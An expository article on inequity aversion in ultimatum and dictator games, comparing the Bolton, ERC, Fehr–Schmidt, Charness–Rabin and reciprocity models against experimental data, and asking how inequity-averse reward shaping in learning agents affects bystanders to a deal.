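# Inequity aversion in AI bargaining and the welfare of third parties

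## Basic ideas of bargaining games, bystanders and reward shaping

Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal outcomes. A person who has it may turn down money rather than accept a much smaller share than a partner's, or give money away rather than keep a much larger one. Economists use the idea to explain how people behave in laboratory bargaining games, and AI researchers have since built it into the rewards that artificial agents learn from. Much of this work concerns the people or agents who take part in the game. But many bargains affect bystanders, such as the customers of two firms that agree on a price, or the tenants of a house whose sale two owners are negotiating. Whether inequity aversion in the bargainers helps these bystanders is a separate question, and framing it properly requires ideas from both economics and AI.

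### Dividing ten dollars

The ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982, has two players and a fixed sum of money, say $10. One player, the proposer, offers a way to divide the money. If the other player, the responder, accepts, they divide it that way. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing.

Suppose both players care only about their own money, and the proposer knows this. A responder offered $1 accepts, because rejecting it would leave them with $0. They would accept one cent for the same reason. The proposer can predict this, so they offer the smallest coin and keep the rest.

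People play quite differently. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, report that the vast majority of offers are between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, here $4 to $5, and that responders reject offers below 20 percent with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that the average offer was 40 percent and that responders rejected 16 percent of offers. In a Slovak experiment that Cooper and Kagel (2009) describe in *Other Regarding Preferences*, a large increase in the stakes cut the rejection rate for offers below half from 26 to 14 percent, but lowered the average offer only from 45 to 43 percent.

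The dictator game removes the responder's veto, so the proposer's division of the $10 is final and a selfish proposer gives nothing. According to Fehr and Schmidt's survey, recipients in experiments get 10 to 25 percent on average, or $1 to $2.50, and individual gifts cluster at zero and at half.

### Why rejections and offers are different kinds of evidence

A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 gives up $2. Experimenters can rule out theNOTION that the responder is building a reputation for toughness to get better offers later by having anonymous strangers play only once. This is why Fehr and Schmidt (2000), in *Theories of Fairness and Reciprocity*, rely on laboratory evidence rather than everyday examples of fairness. The responder also moves last, so they have nobody else's behaviour to predict. They must therefore either care about something besides the money or be making a mistake.

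Some economists have defended the second possibility. Roth and Erev, and separately Binmore, Gale and Samuelson, simulated players who care only about money and learn from experience. Rejecting a low offer costs the responder little but the proposer a lot, so responders are slow to learn to accept low offers, while proposers quickly learn to offer more. Responders then rarely see the low offers from which they could learn. Play in the simulations often took thousands of rounds to come close to the selfish prediction. A related argument is that people bring habits into the laboratory from ordinary life, where they meet the same partners again and toughness benefits them.

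Fehr and Schmidt cite an experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher as evidence against the habit argument. Subjects played ten ultimatum games, each against a new opponent. Proposers knew nothing of the responder's past in one condition and could see the responder's full record in the other. Slightly more than 80 percent of the 72 responders held out for more when their record was visible, and they adjusted almost immediately when the condition changed. People who understand that much strategy presumably also understand that accepting $2 earns them more than rejecting it. The mistake theory therefore looks weak as an account of such simple choices, although learning may well shape behaviour in more complicated games.

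So a rejection is good evidence of a motive beyond money, but it does not show which motive. The responder may dislike the gap between $2 and $8, or may want to punish the person who proposed it. Blount tested this in 1995 by asking responders for the lowest offer they would accept from different sources. Cooper and Kagel report that responders would accept less when a computer generated the offer at random than when a human proposer with a stake in the outcome made it. Oddly, they were not more lenient when the offer came from a human third party with nothing to gain. At least part of the apparent dislike of inequality therefore depends on how the inequality came about, which a formula containing only payoffs does not capture.

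Generous offers are much weaker evidence, because a selfish proposer may earn more by making them. Suppose that responders reject $1 half the time and always accept $5. Offering $1 then earns the proposer $9 half the time, or $4.50 on average, while offering $5 earns a certain $5. A proposer with no interest in fairness should therefore split the money evenly. These numbers are illustrative, but Cooper and Kagel put the offer that maximises a proposer's expected income at around 40 to 45 percent, which is about what people really offer.

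Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, tried to separate the two explanations. If fairness alone produced the generous offers, removing the veto should not change them. They ran the ultimatum game and the dictator game, which has no veto, with and without real payment. When the money was real, offers differed significantly between the two games, and doubling the sum did not change this. The most common offer was an even split in the ultimatum game and zero in the dictator game. Suleiman also found that the veto influenced offers, by weakening it instead of removing it. In his version, a rejection destroyed only a fraction of the money. With that fraction at 80 percent, rejecting a split of $9 to $1 would leave the players with $1.80 and $0.20. Proposers offered much more as the fraction rose.

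Fear of rejection explains a good part of the generosity, but not why some dictators still give something. How much it explains seems to vary. *Social preferences across different populations*, a joint analysis of 96 ultimatum and 144 dictator results, found that the difference between the games was less likely to reach statistical significance in less economically developed countries. What dictators give also depends on the options they have. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an atlas of replications, Zhang and Ortmann rechecked a large meta-study by Engel and found it robust except on one point. Engel had reported that letting dictators take money from the recipient made no significant difference, but they found that it did. The $1 to $2.50 is therefore not a fixed amount of kindness that people show in every situation.

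### Absolute and relative payoff

The discussion below relies mainly on two motives. The absolute payoff motive is wanting more for oneself, whatever others get. The relative payoff motive is caring how one's own payoff compares with the payoffs of others. Suppose a responder is offered $2 and the proposer would keep $8. A responder with only the absolute motive would accept, since rejecting means losing the $2. The relative motive counts against accepting, because it would leave the responder $6 behind the proposer, while rejecting would leave them equal. The responder's choice depends on the strength of each motive, and economists have written several formulas for weighing them.

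Inequity aversion is a relative payoff motive that has two forms. Disadvantageous inequity aversion, the dislike of getting less than others, can explain why the responder rejects. Advantageous inequity aversion, the dislike of getting more, can explain why a dictator gives money away. An altruist would also give money away, so a gift of $2 in a dictator game does not show which motive the dictator has. Fehr and Schmidt define an altruist as someone who always values an increase in another person's resources, whereas an inequity-averse person values the increase only if it makes the allocation more equal, and may resent it otherwise.

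Inequity aversion also depends on whose payoffs a player compares with their own. Fehr and Schmidt call these people the "relevant reference group". This condition is easy to overlook with only two players, because the group is obvious. It is no longer obvious when a third person is present, and a bargainer can be very averse to inequality within a group that leaves that person out.

### The person outside the deal

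A bystander is a person or agent whose payoff depends on a deal but who can neither propose nor veto it. Experimenters often call a bystander a "dummy player" or "third party". In Fehr and Fischbacher's third-party punishment game, however, the third party is an observer who, unlike a bystander, can affect the outcome by paying to reduce a dictator's income. Roughly 60 percent of these observers did so when the dictator gave away less than half, which is an encouraging sign of people's willingness to defend others.

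The recipient in a dictator game is more like a bystander, because that player also has no veto, and gets far less than a responder who has one. A bystander to an ultimatum game may be in an even worse position, because the proposer has to satisfy a responder with a limited amount of money.

Bystanders can depend on a deal in different ways, however. Some receive a share of it. The proposer might divide the $10 as $5, $4 and $1, with the last dollar going to a bystander, and if the responder rejects, all three get nothing. Other bystanders gain or lose when talks fail. The rules might pay a bystander $3 if the responder rejects, or take $3 away, much as a rail strike hurts passengers when managers and drivers cannot agree. This bystander's payoff depends only on whether there is a deal, not on how the money is split. Still other bystanders lose when talks succeed. Two players might divide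 $10 on condition that a bystander loses $5, much as two firms that fix a price divide money that comes from their customers.

The same act can help or harm a bystander, depending on which of these situations applies. When a responder angrily rejects an unequal offer, a bystander with a share in the deal loses that share, but a bystander whom the deal would have harmed is spared. A bystander with a stake in breakdown gains if the payment is positive and loses if it is negative. The responder may not have considered the bystander in any of these cases, so a good outcome for the bystander does not prove that anyone cared about them.

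### Agents that learn from reward

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which behaviour brings the most reward, where a reward is just a number that it receives after acting. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a method in which each agent keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for every available action. After acting, the agent compares its old estimate with the reward it has just received plus the best it now expects from the next step, and moves the estimate towards that total. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes a random one, so that it keeps discovering alternatives. The quantity it learns to maximise is

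$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

the expected sum of the rewards $r_t$ at each step $t$, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. At 0.99, the default in these experiments, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one.

If such an agent plays the responder and its reward equals the dollars it receives, accepting $2 yields a reward of 2 and rejecting yields 0. With enough practice, the agent accepts $2, or any other positive amount, because its only motive is the absolute payoff.

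Learning gets harder when several agents learn at once, because the right action for each depends on what the others do, and the others keep changing. Leibo and colleagues had each agent treat its partner as part of the environment, so as the partner learned, the environment appeared to change. The simulated ultimatum players had a similar problem, in that the responders ran out of chances to learn because the proposers were learning faster.

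Groups of learners are especially prone to go wrong in a social dilemma, where behaviour that benefits each individual leaves the group worse off. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version that Leibo and colleagues give, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and the exploited cooperator 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), yet two defectors get only 1 each when they could have had 3. Researchers now study the same conflict in small video-game worlds, where cooperation is a pattern of behaviour rather than a single move. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers a suite of such environments built to run faster than earlier ones.

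In one of these worlds, Gathering, two agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each. Each agent can fire a beam that removes the other from play for a while. Hitting the other agent earns nothing, but Leibo and colleagues found that the agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce, since a rival out of play can't collect any. The harm was a by-product of a reward that did not include the other agent's losses.

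Reward shaping is one way to change this. The designer adds a term to the reward the environment gives, and the agent learns from the total. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, penalized agents for getting less or more than the others, and groups of agents cooperated better as a result. In the ultimatum game, suppose the designer deducts 50 cents from the responder's reward for every dollar by which the proposer is ahead. Accepting $2 when the proposer keeps $8 now yields a reward of 2 minus 3, or −1, while rejecting still yields 0. The agent learns to reject the offer, although the dollar payoffs have not changed.

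In these experiments, an agent that suffers from another's greed in a social dilemma is itself a player. It acts, it collects rewards that others can compare with their own, and in the games that Hughes and colleagues used, it can even fine the offender. A bystander may be unable to do any of this, so it remains open whether making agents dislike inequality also makes people outside the deal safer. An agent that dislikes being ahead might well leave something for the bystander, provided that its reward counts the bystander among those it can be ahead of. If the reward compares only the two bargainers, an even split of $10 that costs somebody else $5 incurs no penalty.

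## Choosing a formula for absolute and relative payoff

A formula for a bargainer's motives gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the bargainer prefers. All the formulas below include the player's own money, but they differ in what else they include, and this affects both when a responder rejects an offer and how much a dictator gives. The example used to compare them is an ultimatum offer that splits $10 into $2 for the responder and $8 for the proposer. In the formulas, $x_i$ is the payoff of the player whose motives are being described, $x_j$ is the payoff of another player, and $n$ is the number of players.

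### Bolton's two kinds of money

Bolton (1991), in *A Comparative Model of Bargaining*, suggested that bargainers behave as if they were negotiating over absolute and relative money at once. Absolute money is cash, and relative money is the disparity between one player's cash and the other's. He wanted to explain experiments in which two players take turns making offers, where the results kept departing from the selfish prediction. For two players, one can write the idea as

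$$U_i = u\left(x_i, \frac{x_i}{x_j}\right),$$

where $u$ rises with the player's cash, and also rises with the ratio as long as the player is behind. Once the player is level or ahead, only the cash matters.

A responder who accepts the $2 gets 2 in cash and a ratio of 2 to 8, or 0.25. If the responder rejects it, both players get nothing, which counts as a ratio of 1. The responder rejects if $u(0, 1)$ is greater than $u(2, 0.25)$. This explains how a rejection can make sense, but predicting which offers a responder will reject requires a specific $u$.

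Bolton also predicted that bargainers in a tournament would behave in line with the selfish theory, and he found some support for this. A plausible reason is that a tournament changes whom people compare themselves with. A responder competing against other responders loses both money and rank by turning down $2.

The model cannot explain gifts. A dictator with $10 is already ahead, so they lose money by giving and gain nothing. Two later models explain gifts by assuming that players dislike being ahead as well as behind.

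### ERC: own payoff and own share

Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC*, named their model after equity, reciprocity and competition, the kinds of behaviour that they hoped to explain with it. A player in ERC cares about their own payoff and about their share of all the money paid out:

$$U_i = v_i(x_i, \sigma_i), \qquad \sigma_i = \frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}.$$

For any fixed payoff $x_i$, the player is happiest when the share $\sigma_i$ is the equal share, $1/n$ (one half with two players). If nobody gets anything, the model sets every share to $1/n$.

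The rejection threshold follows from this without any further detail about $v_i$. Suppose the responder's share of a sum $c$ rises from zero towards one half. Their cash rises and their share gets closer to the ideal, so accepting becomes steadily more attractive, while the value of rejecting stays at $v_i(0, \tfrac12)$. At an even split accepting is clearly better, since the share is ideal either way and accepting also brings cash. There is therefore a single share $\bar{s}$, somewhere below one half, at which the responder switches from rejecting to accepting:

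$$v_i(c\bar{s}, \bar{s}) = v_i(0, \tfrac12).$$

To get a number out of this, one has to pick a function. A simple one that meets the conditions is

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{b}{2}\left(\sigma_i - \frac12\right)^2,$$

where $b$ measures how much the player minds an unequal share. Accepting $2 of $10 is then worth $2 - 0.045b$, and rejecting is worth 0, so the responder rejects if $b$ is above about 44.

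With this function, the threshold depends on how much money is at stake. A responder with $b = 44.4$ requires at least $2 out of $10, or 20 percent, but only about $4.60 out of $100, which is less than 5 percent. The penalty depends only on the share, so a large enough amount of cash outweighs it. People in the Slovak experiment also rejected offers less often at higher stakes, although a fall in the threshold as steep as this one would be surprising.

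The same function also produces moderate gifts. A dictator with $b = 44.4$ keeps 72.5 percent of the $10 and gives away $2.75. A small first gift removes a lot of the penalty, but each further dollar removes less, so the dictator eventually stops giving.

### Fehr–Schmidt: own payoff minus the gaps

In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, measured relative payoff by the gap between the player and each other person:

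$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_i - x_j, 0).$$

The first sum adds up how far the player is behind each person who has more, and the second adds up how far the player is ahead of each person who has less. The weight $\alpha_i$ is the strength of disadvantageous inequity aversion, and $\beta_i$ is the strength of advantageous inequity aversion. Dividing by $n-1$ keeps inequality from mattering more just because more people are playing. The formula does not include gaps between two other people.

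Fehr and Schmidt assume that $\beta_i$ is no larger than $\alpha_i$, because people usually mind being behind more than being ahead. They also assume that $\beta_i$ is at least 0 and below 1. A player with $\beta_i = 0.5$ who is ahead of one other person is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to that person. At $\beta_i = 1$ the player would be willing to throw away a dollar to be less far ahead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider very implausible. They believe that some people enjoy being ahead, which means a negative $\beta_i$, but they leave out such people because including them would hardly change the outcome of the games in the paper.

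There is no such ceiling on $\alpha_i$. A player who is behind will give up a dollar if doing so costs the other player at least $(1+\alpha_i)/\alpha_i$ dollars. At $\alpha_i = 4$, the threshold is only $1.25.

For the $2 offer, accepting is worth $2 - 6\alpha$, since the responder would be $6 behind. They reject if $\alpha$ is above one third. More generally, if the responder's share is $s$ and the proposer's is $1-s$, accepting an offer below half is worth $s - \alpha(1-2s)$. Setting this to zero gives the threshold

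$$s' = \frac{\alpha}{1+2\alpha}.$$

A responder with an $\alpha$ of 0.75 rejects offers below 30 percent of the sum, and one with an $\alpha$ of 1 rejects offers below a third. The threshold never reaches one half, however large $\alpha$ gets. Above half, the responder is ahead, and a $\beta$ below 1 is too small to make them reject the offer. The threshold is a share of the sum, so unlike in the ERC example, it is the same for $10 and $100. The linear formula therefore cannot reproduce the Slovak result unless $\alpha$ falls as the stakes rise.

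A dictator who gives away $g$ dollars of the $10, up to half, is ahead by $10 - 2g$. Their utility is

$$(10 - g) - \beta(10 - 2g) = 10(1-\beta) + (2\beta - 1)g.$$

Each dollar given costs the dictator a dollar but narrows the gap by two. Every dollar up to the even split is therefore worth giving if $\beta$ is above 0.5, and none is if $\beta$ is below 0.5, so the dictator gives either $5 or nothing. Only a dictator with a $\beta$ of exactly 0.5 might give $2, because they are indifferent between all gifts up to the even split.

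Real dictators are less extreme. Fehr and Schmidt report that about 60 percent of dictators in Forsythe and colleagues' experiments gave something, but less than half. They concede that the data refute their prediction here, and suggest making the penalty for being ahead grow faster than the gap. For example, if the penalty is the square of the gap divided by 24, a dictator with $10 gives exactly $2. Beyond that point, giving another dollar reduces the penalty by less than a dollar. The drawback of this change is that the formula is no longer linear.

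Fehr and Schmidt's simple formula has the advantage of also covering games in which people look selfish. Roth and colleagues ran a market game in four countries in which nine proposers competed to make the best offer to one responder. Within five or six rounds, the responder was getting almost all of the money. Fehr and Schmidt prove that this outcome follows for any values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A proposer who refuses to outbid the rest can't create equality, because someone else will win the deal anyway, but bidding slightly more turns some of the inequality in the proposer's favour. Selfish behaviour in a competitive market is therefore weak evidence that the traders are selfish people.

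### Charness–Rabin: the total and the worst-off

Charness and Rabin replaced the gaps with two other concerns, the total payoff and the payoff of whoever gets least. Cox and Sadiraj (2005), in *Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences*, write out the version without reciprocity, which with $\kappa$ for the weight on others is

$$U_i = (1-\kappa)x_i + \kappa\left[\delta \min_j x_j + (1-\delta)\sum_j x_j\right].$$

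A player with $\kappa = 0$ is selfish, and a higher $\kappa$ gives more weight to the part in brackets, where $\delta$ sets how much the worst-off person's payoff counts compared with the total. Economists call concern for the worst-off a maximin preference and concern for the total an efficiency preference.

Under this formula, accepting $2 of $10 is worth $2 + 8\kappa(1-\delta)$, and rejecting is worth 0. The responder would accept this or any other positive offer, whatever the weights, because rejecting lowers the responder's payoff, the lowest payoff and the total. To explain rejections, Charness and Rabin need the full version of their model, in which players withdraw their concern from anyone who has misbehaved.

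The linear version shares Fehr–Schmidt's problem of predicting that dictators give either half or nothing. Up to an even split, each dollar given lowers the dictator's utility by $1-\kappa$ through their own payoff and raises it by $\kappa\delta$ through the lowest payoff, while the total stays at $10. The dictator therefore gives half if $\kappa(1+\delta)$ is above 1 and nothing if it is below.

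### Reciprocity: why the offer was made

None of the formulas so far can explain why Blount's responders were more lenient with a random computer. Reciprocity models deal with this by letting the weight on the other player's payoff change with how that player behaves. In *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*, one variable, $\theta$, stands for the player's emotional state, positive for gratitude and negative for resentment. A linear version of the idea is

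$$U_i = x_i + \theta x_j.$$

Accepting the $2 is now worth $2 + 8\theta$, so the responder rejects if $\theta$ is below −0.25, that is, if they would pay more than 25 cents to take a dollar from the proposer. If a computer generated the offer, the responder may have nobody to resent. In that case $\theta$ is zero and the responder takes the $2.

The best-known reciprocity models differ mainly in what determines this weight. In Rabin's 1993 model it depends on intentions, because players want to be kind to those who mean to treat them fairly and to hurt those who don't. In Levine's model people vary in how altruistic or spiteful they are, and they care less about someone they believe to be spiteful, so a low offer matters for what it reveals about the proposer. Falk and Fischbacher's model considers both the outcome and the intention behind it, so players can feel some resentment at an unequal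 offer that nobody intended.

These models are harder to use because the analyst needs to know the players' beliefs as well as their payoffs. To judge an intention, a responder has to consider what the proposer believed and what else the proposer could have offered. Rabin's model also applies only to two players who move simultaneously. Fehr and Schmidt point out that if one applies it to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first, the second player may cooperate even after the first has defected. Hardly anyone does that in experiments. Falk and Fischbacher's model avoids this problem.

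Fehr and Schmidt also defend their own formula. People usually infer bad intentions from unequal offers, so someone who wants to punish bad intentions will behave as if they disliked being behind. On this reading, $\alpha$ can represent either motive or a mixture of both. That is reasonable when people choose the offers, but an $\alpha$ measured with human proposers will predict too many rejections when a random device generates them.

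The formulas are also more similar than they look. For a player who is behind, the two-person Fehr–Schmidt formula is the same as $(1+\alpha)x_i - \alpha x_j$, which puts a negative weight on the other player's money. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a model that combines social preferences and moral concerns. They show that a player rejects positive offers if and only if the player has some degree of spite. Moral concerns still matter in the model, but they do not cause the rejections. Resentment and inequity aversion can therefore both explain why a responder gives up $2, and experimenters need other situations to distinguish them.

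Kindness may work differently from punishment. In *Understanding Social Preferences*, which presents their model with data from 29 games and 1,697 decisions, Charness and Rabin write that Rabin's earlier work misleadingly attributed helpful sacrifices to gratitude. People mostly made such sacrifices just as readily when they had no reason to feel grateful.

### Choosing between divisions of money

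If Fehr–Schmidt and ERC are right about what people want, they should predict best when people choose between divisions of money with nobody to punish or impress. Engelmann and Strobel (2001) tested this in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* with 376 students in an introductory economics course in Berlin. Each student chose one of three ways to divide money between themselves and two others. The experimenters later formed random groups of three and carried out one member's choice. In most versions, the chooser's own payoff was the same in all three options, so selfishness could not determine the choice.

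The table shows five of the ten versions. Each option lists the payoffs in German marks, with the chooser's in the middle.

| Version | Option A | Option B | Option C | ERC predicts | Fehr–Schmidt predicts | Students choosing A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 8.2, **5.6**, 4.6 | 8.8, **5.6**, 3.6 | 9.4, **5.6**, 2.6 | C | A | 57, 7, 4 |
| E | 9.4, **6.4**, 2.6 | 8.4, **6.4**, 3.2 | 7.4, **6.4**, 3.8 | A | C | 27, 16, 25 |
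| N | 16, **8**, 5 | 13, **8**, 3 | 10, **8**, 1 | B | C | 21, 8, 1 |
| R | 11, **12**, 2 | 8, **12**, 3 | 5, **12**, 4 | A | A | 8, 6, 16 |
| P | 14, **4**, 5 | 11, **4**, 6 | 8, **4**, 7 | C | C | 18, 2, 10 |

Option A has the largest total in every row. Fehr–Schmidt predicts this option in version F and ERC predicts it in version E, so the two versions together give neither model an unfair advantage. Across both versions, 60 percent of students chose as Fehr–Schmidt predicts and 23 percent as ERC predicts. This favours Fehr–Schmidt, but 62 percent chose the option with the largest total, and neither model includes a preference for larger totals.

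In version N, option A gives both of the other people more than option C does, at no cost to the chooser. The Fehr–Schmidt model predicts C, because C leaves the chooser only 2 marks behind the richest person instead of 8. Only one of 30 students chose C. Engelmann and Strobel also ran two versions in which C paid the chooser up to 2 marks more than A. A purely selfish person should have chosen C in these versions too, but only 10 of 60 students did, while 41 gave up money to choose A.

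The choices in versions R and P suggest that many students cared about both the poorest person's payoff and the total. In R, where the chooser is the richest, the most popular option was the one that gives the poorest person the most. In P, where the chooser is always the poorest and gets 4 marks regardless, the most popular option was the one with the largest total. Charness and Rabin's formula can account for both results, but not for the third of students in P who chose the smallest total.

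Two features of the experiment are reasons for caution. The decision sheet printed the total for each option to prevent arithmetic mistakes, which may have drawn the students' attention to it. The students were also taking an economics course, and in 2006 Fehr and his co-authors debated with Engelmann and Strobel whether economics majors behave differently from other people in such experiments. Engelmann and Strobel claim only that the models seem to need some interaction between the players to work well, not that inequality aversion is unimportant.

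Fehr and Schmidt reply more generally that researchers should infer social preferences from strategic situations, where the person who receives a gift can affect the giver's payoff. *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011) discusses this reply. Inferring preferences this way is reasonable if the aim is to predict bargaining, but it makes the formula a summary of how people behave when others can respond, rather than a general account of which outcomes they like.

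Cox and Sadiraj designed an even simpler test. They gave $10 to each of two people and let one of them, the dictator, send money to the other, tripling every dollar sent. Both start with the same amount, so sending $1 leaves the dictator with $9 and the other person with $13. Under both Fehr–Schmidt and ERC, the dictator should send nothing. But 19 of the 30 dictators sent something, and the average was $3.60. The other 11 could have been selfish, so we don't need inequity aversion to explain anyone's choice in this experiment.

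Charness and Rabin's formula did only somewhat better. A transfer of $1 raises the total by $2 and lowers the smallest payoff by $1, so in the linear version a dictator should send either everything or nothing. About half of the dictators sent an amount in between. Cox and Sadiraj note that a nonlinear version could fit these results.

Cox and Sadiraj's next two experiments are harder to reconcile with Charness and Rabin's model. In groups of four, they first held the dictator's payoff and the lowest payoff fixed and varied only the total. Of 33 dictators, 5 chose the largest total. That option left two of the other three people with less than the dictator, while the next largest total left only one, so the dictators may have cared about how many people did well. When the total was fixed and only the lowest payoff varied, 2 of 32 dictators chose the option that was best for the worst-off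 person. Cox and Sadiraj use these results to argue for their own model, in which a player puts positive weight on everybody's payoff but more on their own. Without further assumptions about intentions, however, such a player would never reject an offer.

### Estimating α and β

Fehr and Schmidt chose round parameter values that seemed to fit the existing ultimatum experiments, rather than estimating them statistically. Some responders reject offers very close to half, so Fehr and Schmidt gave 10 percent of people an $\alpha$ of 4. They divided the rest evenly among values of 1, 0.5 and 0. They based $\beta$ on what proposers offered, giving 30 percent of people a value of 0, another 30 percent 0.25 and the remaining 40 percent 0.6. The averages are 0.85 for $\alpha$ and 0.315 for $\beta$.

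They then checked these values against other games. In one, four players each decide how much to pay into a common fund that benefits them all. The values imply that groups will almost never sustain cooperation, and 73 percent of people in experiments of this type paid in nothing in the last round. When players can pay to punish each other, the values imply that 61 percent of groups could sustain cooperation, and in experiments about 80 percent of players contributed everything. The match is rough, but a model of purely selfish players predicts no contributions with or without punishment.

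All of these comparisons are between groups of different people. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe a person's motives, the values measured in one game should predict what the same person does in another. Blanco and colleagues tested this with 72 non-economics students in England, who each played four games without learning any results in between. They could calculate both parameters for 61 of the students.

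To measure $\alpha$, they asked students which offers out of £20 they would accept. An ordinary dictator game shows only whether $\beta$ is above or below 0.5, so to measure $\beta$ more precisely, they had students choose repeatedly between keeping £20 while the other person got nothing and an equal payment to both, which ranged from £0 to £20 each. Someone who is indifferent between keeping £20 alone and both getting £12 is willing to give up £8 to remove a gap of £20, so their $\beta$ is 8/20, or 0.4.

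The distribution of $\alpha$ was close to what Fehr and Schmidt had assumed, but the distribution of $\beta$ was significantly different, with 56 percent of students at 0.5 or above instead of the assumed 40 percent. Fitting a single pair of values to all the games, Blanco and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.91 (standard error 0.26) and $\beta$ at 0.38 (standard error 0.12). They compare this with Goeree and Holt's estimates from seven bargaining games, where $\alpha$ was 0.86, and $\beta$ was 0.66 for proposers but 0.12 for responders. Across these studies, $\alpha$ therefore looks fairly stable at around 0.9, while $\beta$ seems to depend much more on the situation.

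Two of Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions did not hold for individuals. For 23 of the 61 students, $\beta$ (how much they mind being ahead) was larger than $\alpha$ (how much they mind being behind), which Fehr and Schmidt had ruled out. The two parameters were also essentially uncorrelated, whereas Fehr and Schmidt had assumed that people who mind being behind more also mind being ahead more.

The predictions from one game to another were also weak. Students with a $\beta$ above 0.5 should offer half in the ultimatum game. The number who offered half, 29, was close to the 33 predicted, but they were often not the same students. Only 18 of the 33 offered half, as did 11 of the 26 students with a $\beta$ below 0.5, and this difference could easily be chance. In a two-player version of the common fund, students with a $\beta$ below 0.3 should have paid in nothing, but 13 out of 20 paid in something.

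The model did better in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moved first. It predicts that students with a $\beta$ above 0.3 will cooperate if the first player does, and 19 of 41 did, compared with 4 of 20 among the others. $\beta$ therefore helped to predict who would cooperate, although the model greatly overestimated how many would.

Fehr and Schmidt's point about strategic situations explains part of this. Blanco and colleagues measured $\beta$ in a game where the other person could not respond, so it may have missed the reciprocity that matters elsewhere. But they measured $\alpha$ in the ultimatum game, where the responder can punish the proposer, and $\alpha$ still did not predict who would contribute to the common fund or cooperate first. Their explanation is that the formula captures different motives in different games, and that a person with one strong motive need not have the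 others.

The averages can mislead even when they are accurate. A player with an $\alpha$ of 0.91 and a $\beta$ of 0.38 would reject any offer below about $3.23 out of $10 and would give nothing as a dictator. Yet more than half of the students in the same experiment had a $\beta$ high enough to give away half. Simulating a population with one average player therefore leaves out all its generous members, so it is better to use the whole distribution.

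### What each formula is good for

Fehr–Schmidt is the most practical formula for predicting how a group of people will bargain in pairs. It has only two parameters, researchers have estimated both, and the rejection threshold takes one line to calculate. It is much less reliable for predicting what a particular person will do, unless the estimates come from a very similar game.

ERC is useful when players know the total payoff but not what each other player gets, since they can work out their share from the total and their own payoff. It can also account for the effect of higher stakes. However, users must choose a function before they can calculate anything, and ERC did worse than Fehr–Schmidt in Engelmann and Strobel's direct comparison.

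Charness and Rabin's formula suits cases where people divide money among others without fear of retaliation. Engelmann and Strobel's results favour it in these cases, although Cox and Sadiraj's count against it. Studying whether people treat a deliberate offer differently from an accidental one requires a reciprocity model, with the extra work of specifying beliefs.

The designer of a learning agent's reward chooses the agent's motives rather than describing them, so a formula's fit to human data matters less than the behavior it encourages. An agent with Fehr–Schmidt motives will sometimes destroy money to close a gap, like the responder who turns down $2. An agent with the basic Charness–Rabin motives never gains from destroying anyone's money, because none of the formula's three terms can rise when someone's payoff falls and no one else's rises. But it accepts every positive offer, so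 a proposer who discovers this can offer it one cent.

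## Deriving what each formula implies for a bystander

Suppose that two bargainers, A and B, are making a deal that affects a bystander, Z. If A compares their own payoff with both of the others', there are three players in the formula, and the Fehr–Schmidt model gives A the utility

$$U_A = x_A - \frac{\alpha}{2}\left[\max(x_B - x_A, 0) + \max(x_Z - x_A, 0)\right] - \frac{\beta}{2}\left[\max(x_A - x_B, 0) + \max(x_A - x_Z, 0)\right].$$

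The derivations in this section assume that A's reference group includes Z, which is the more favourable assumption for Z. For laboratory games, Fehr and Schmidt include everyone in the reference group, because the subjects arrive as equals who know nothing about each other. They accept that this may not hold elsewhere, and mention Bewley's finding that workers in non-unionised firms compare themselves only with people in their own firm.

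### What a dollar for the bystander is worth

Suppose Z gets one more dollar while the payoffs of A and B stay fixed. If Z has less than A, the dollar narrows a gap that A dislikes, so A's utility rises by $\beta/2$. If Z has more than A, the dollar widens the gap, and A's utility falls by $\alpha/2$. With Blanco and colleagues' estimates of 0.91 for $\alpha$ and 0.38 for $\beta$, A's utility rises by 0.19 when a poorer bystander gets a dollar and falls by 0.46 when a richer one does.

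A Fehr–Schmidt bargainer may pay to hurt a bystander who is better off. Suppose that if A and B each give up $g$, Z loses $h$ but still ends up ahead of both. A favours this if $h$ is above $g(2+\alpha)/\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is 0.91, Z must lose more than about $3.20 for each dollar A pays.

Charness–Rabin bargainers never want to lower Z's payoff for its own sake. In their formula, an extra dollar for Z is worth $\kappa$ if Z is the worst-off and $\kappa(1-\delta)$ otherwise, and neither value can be negative.

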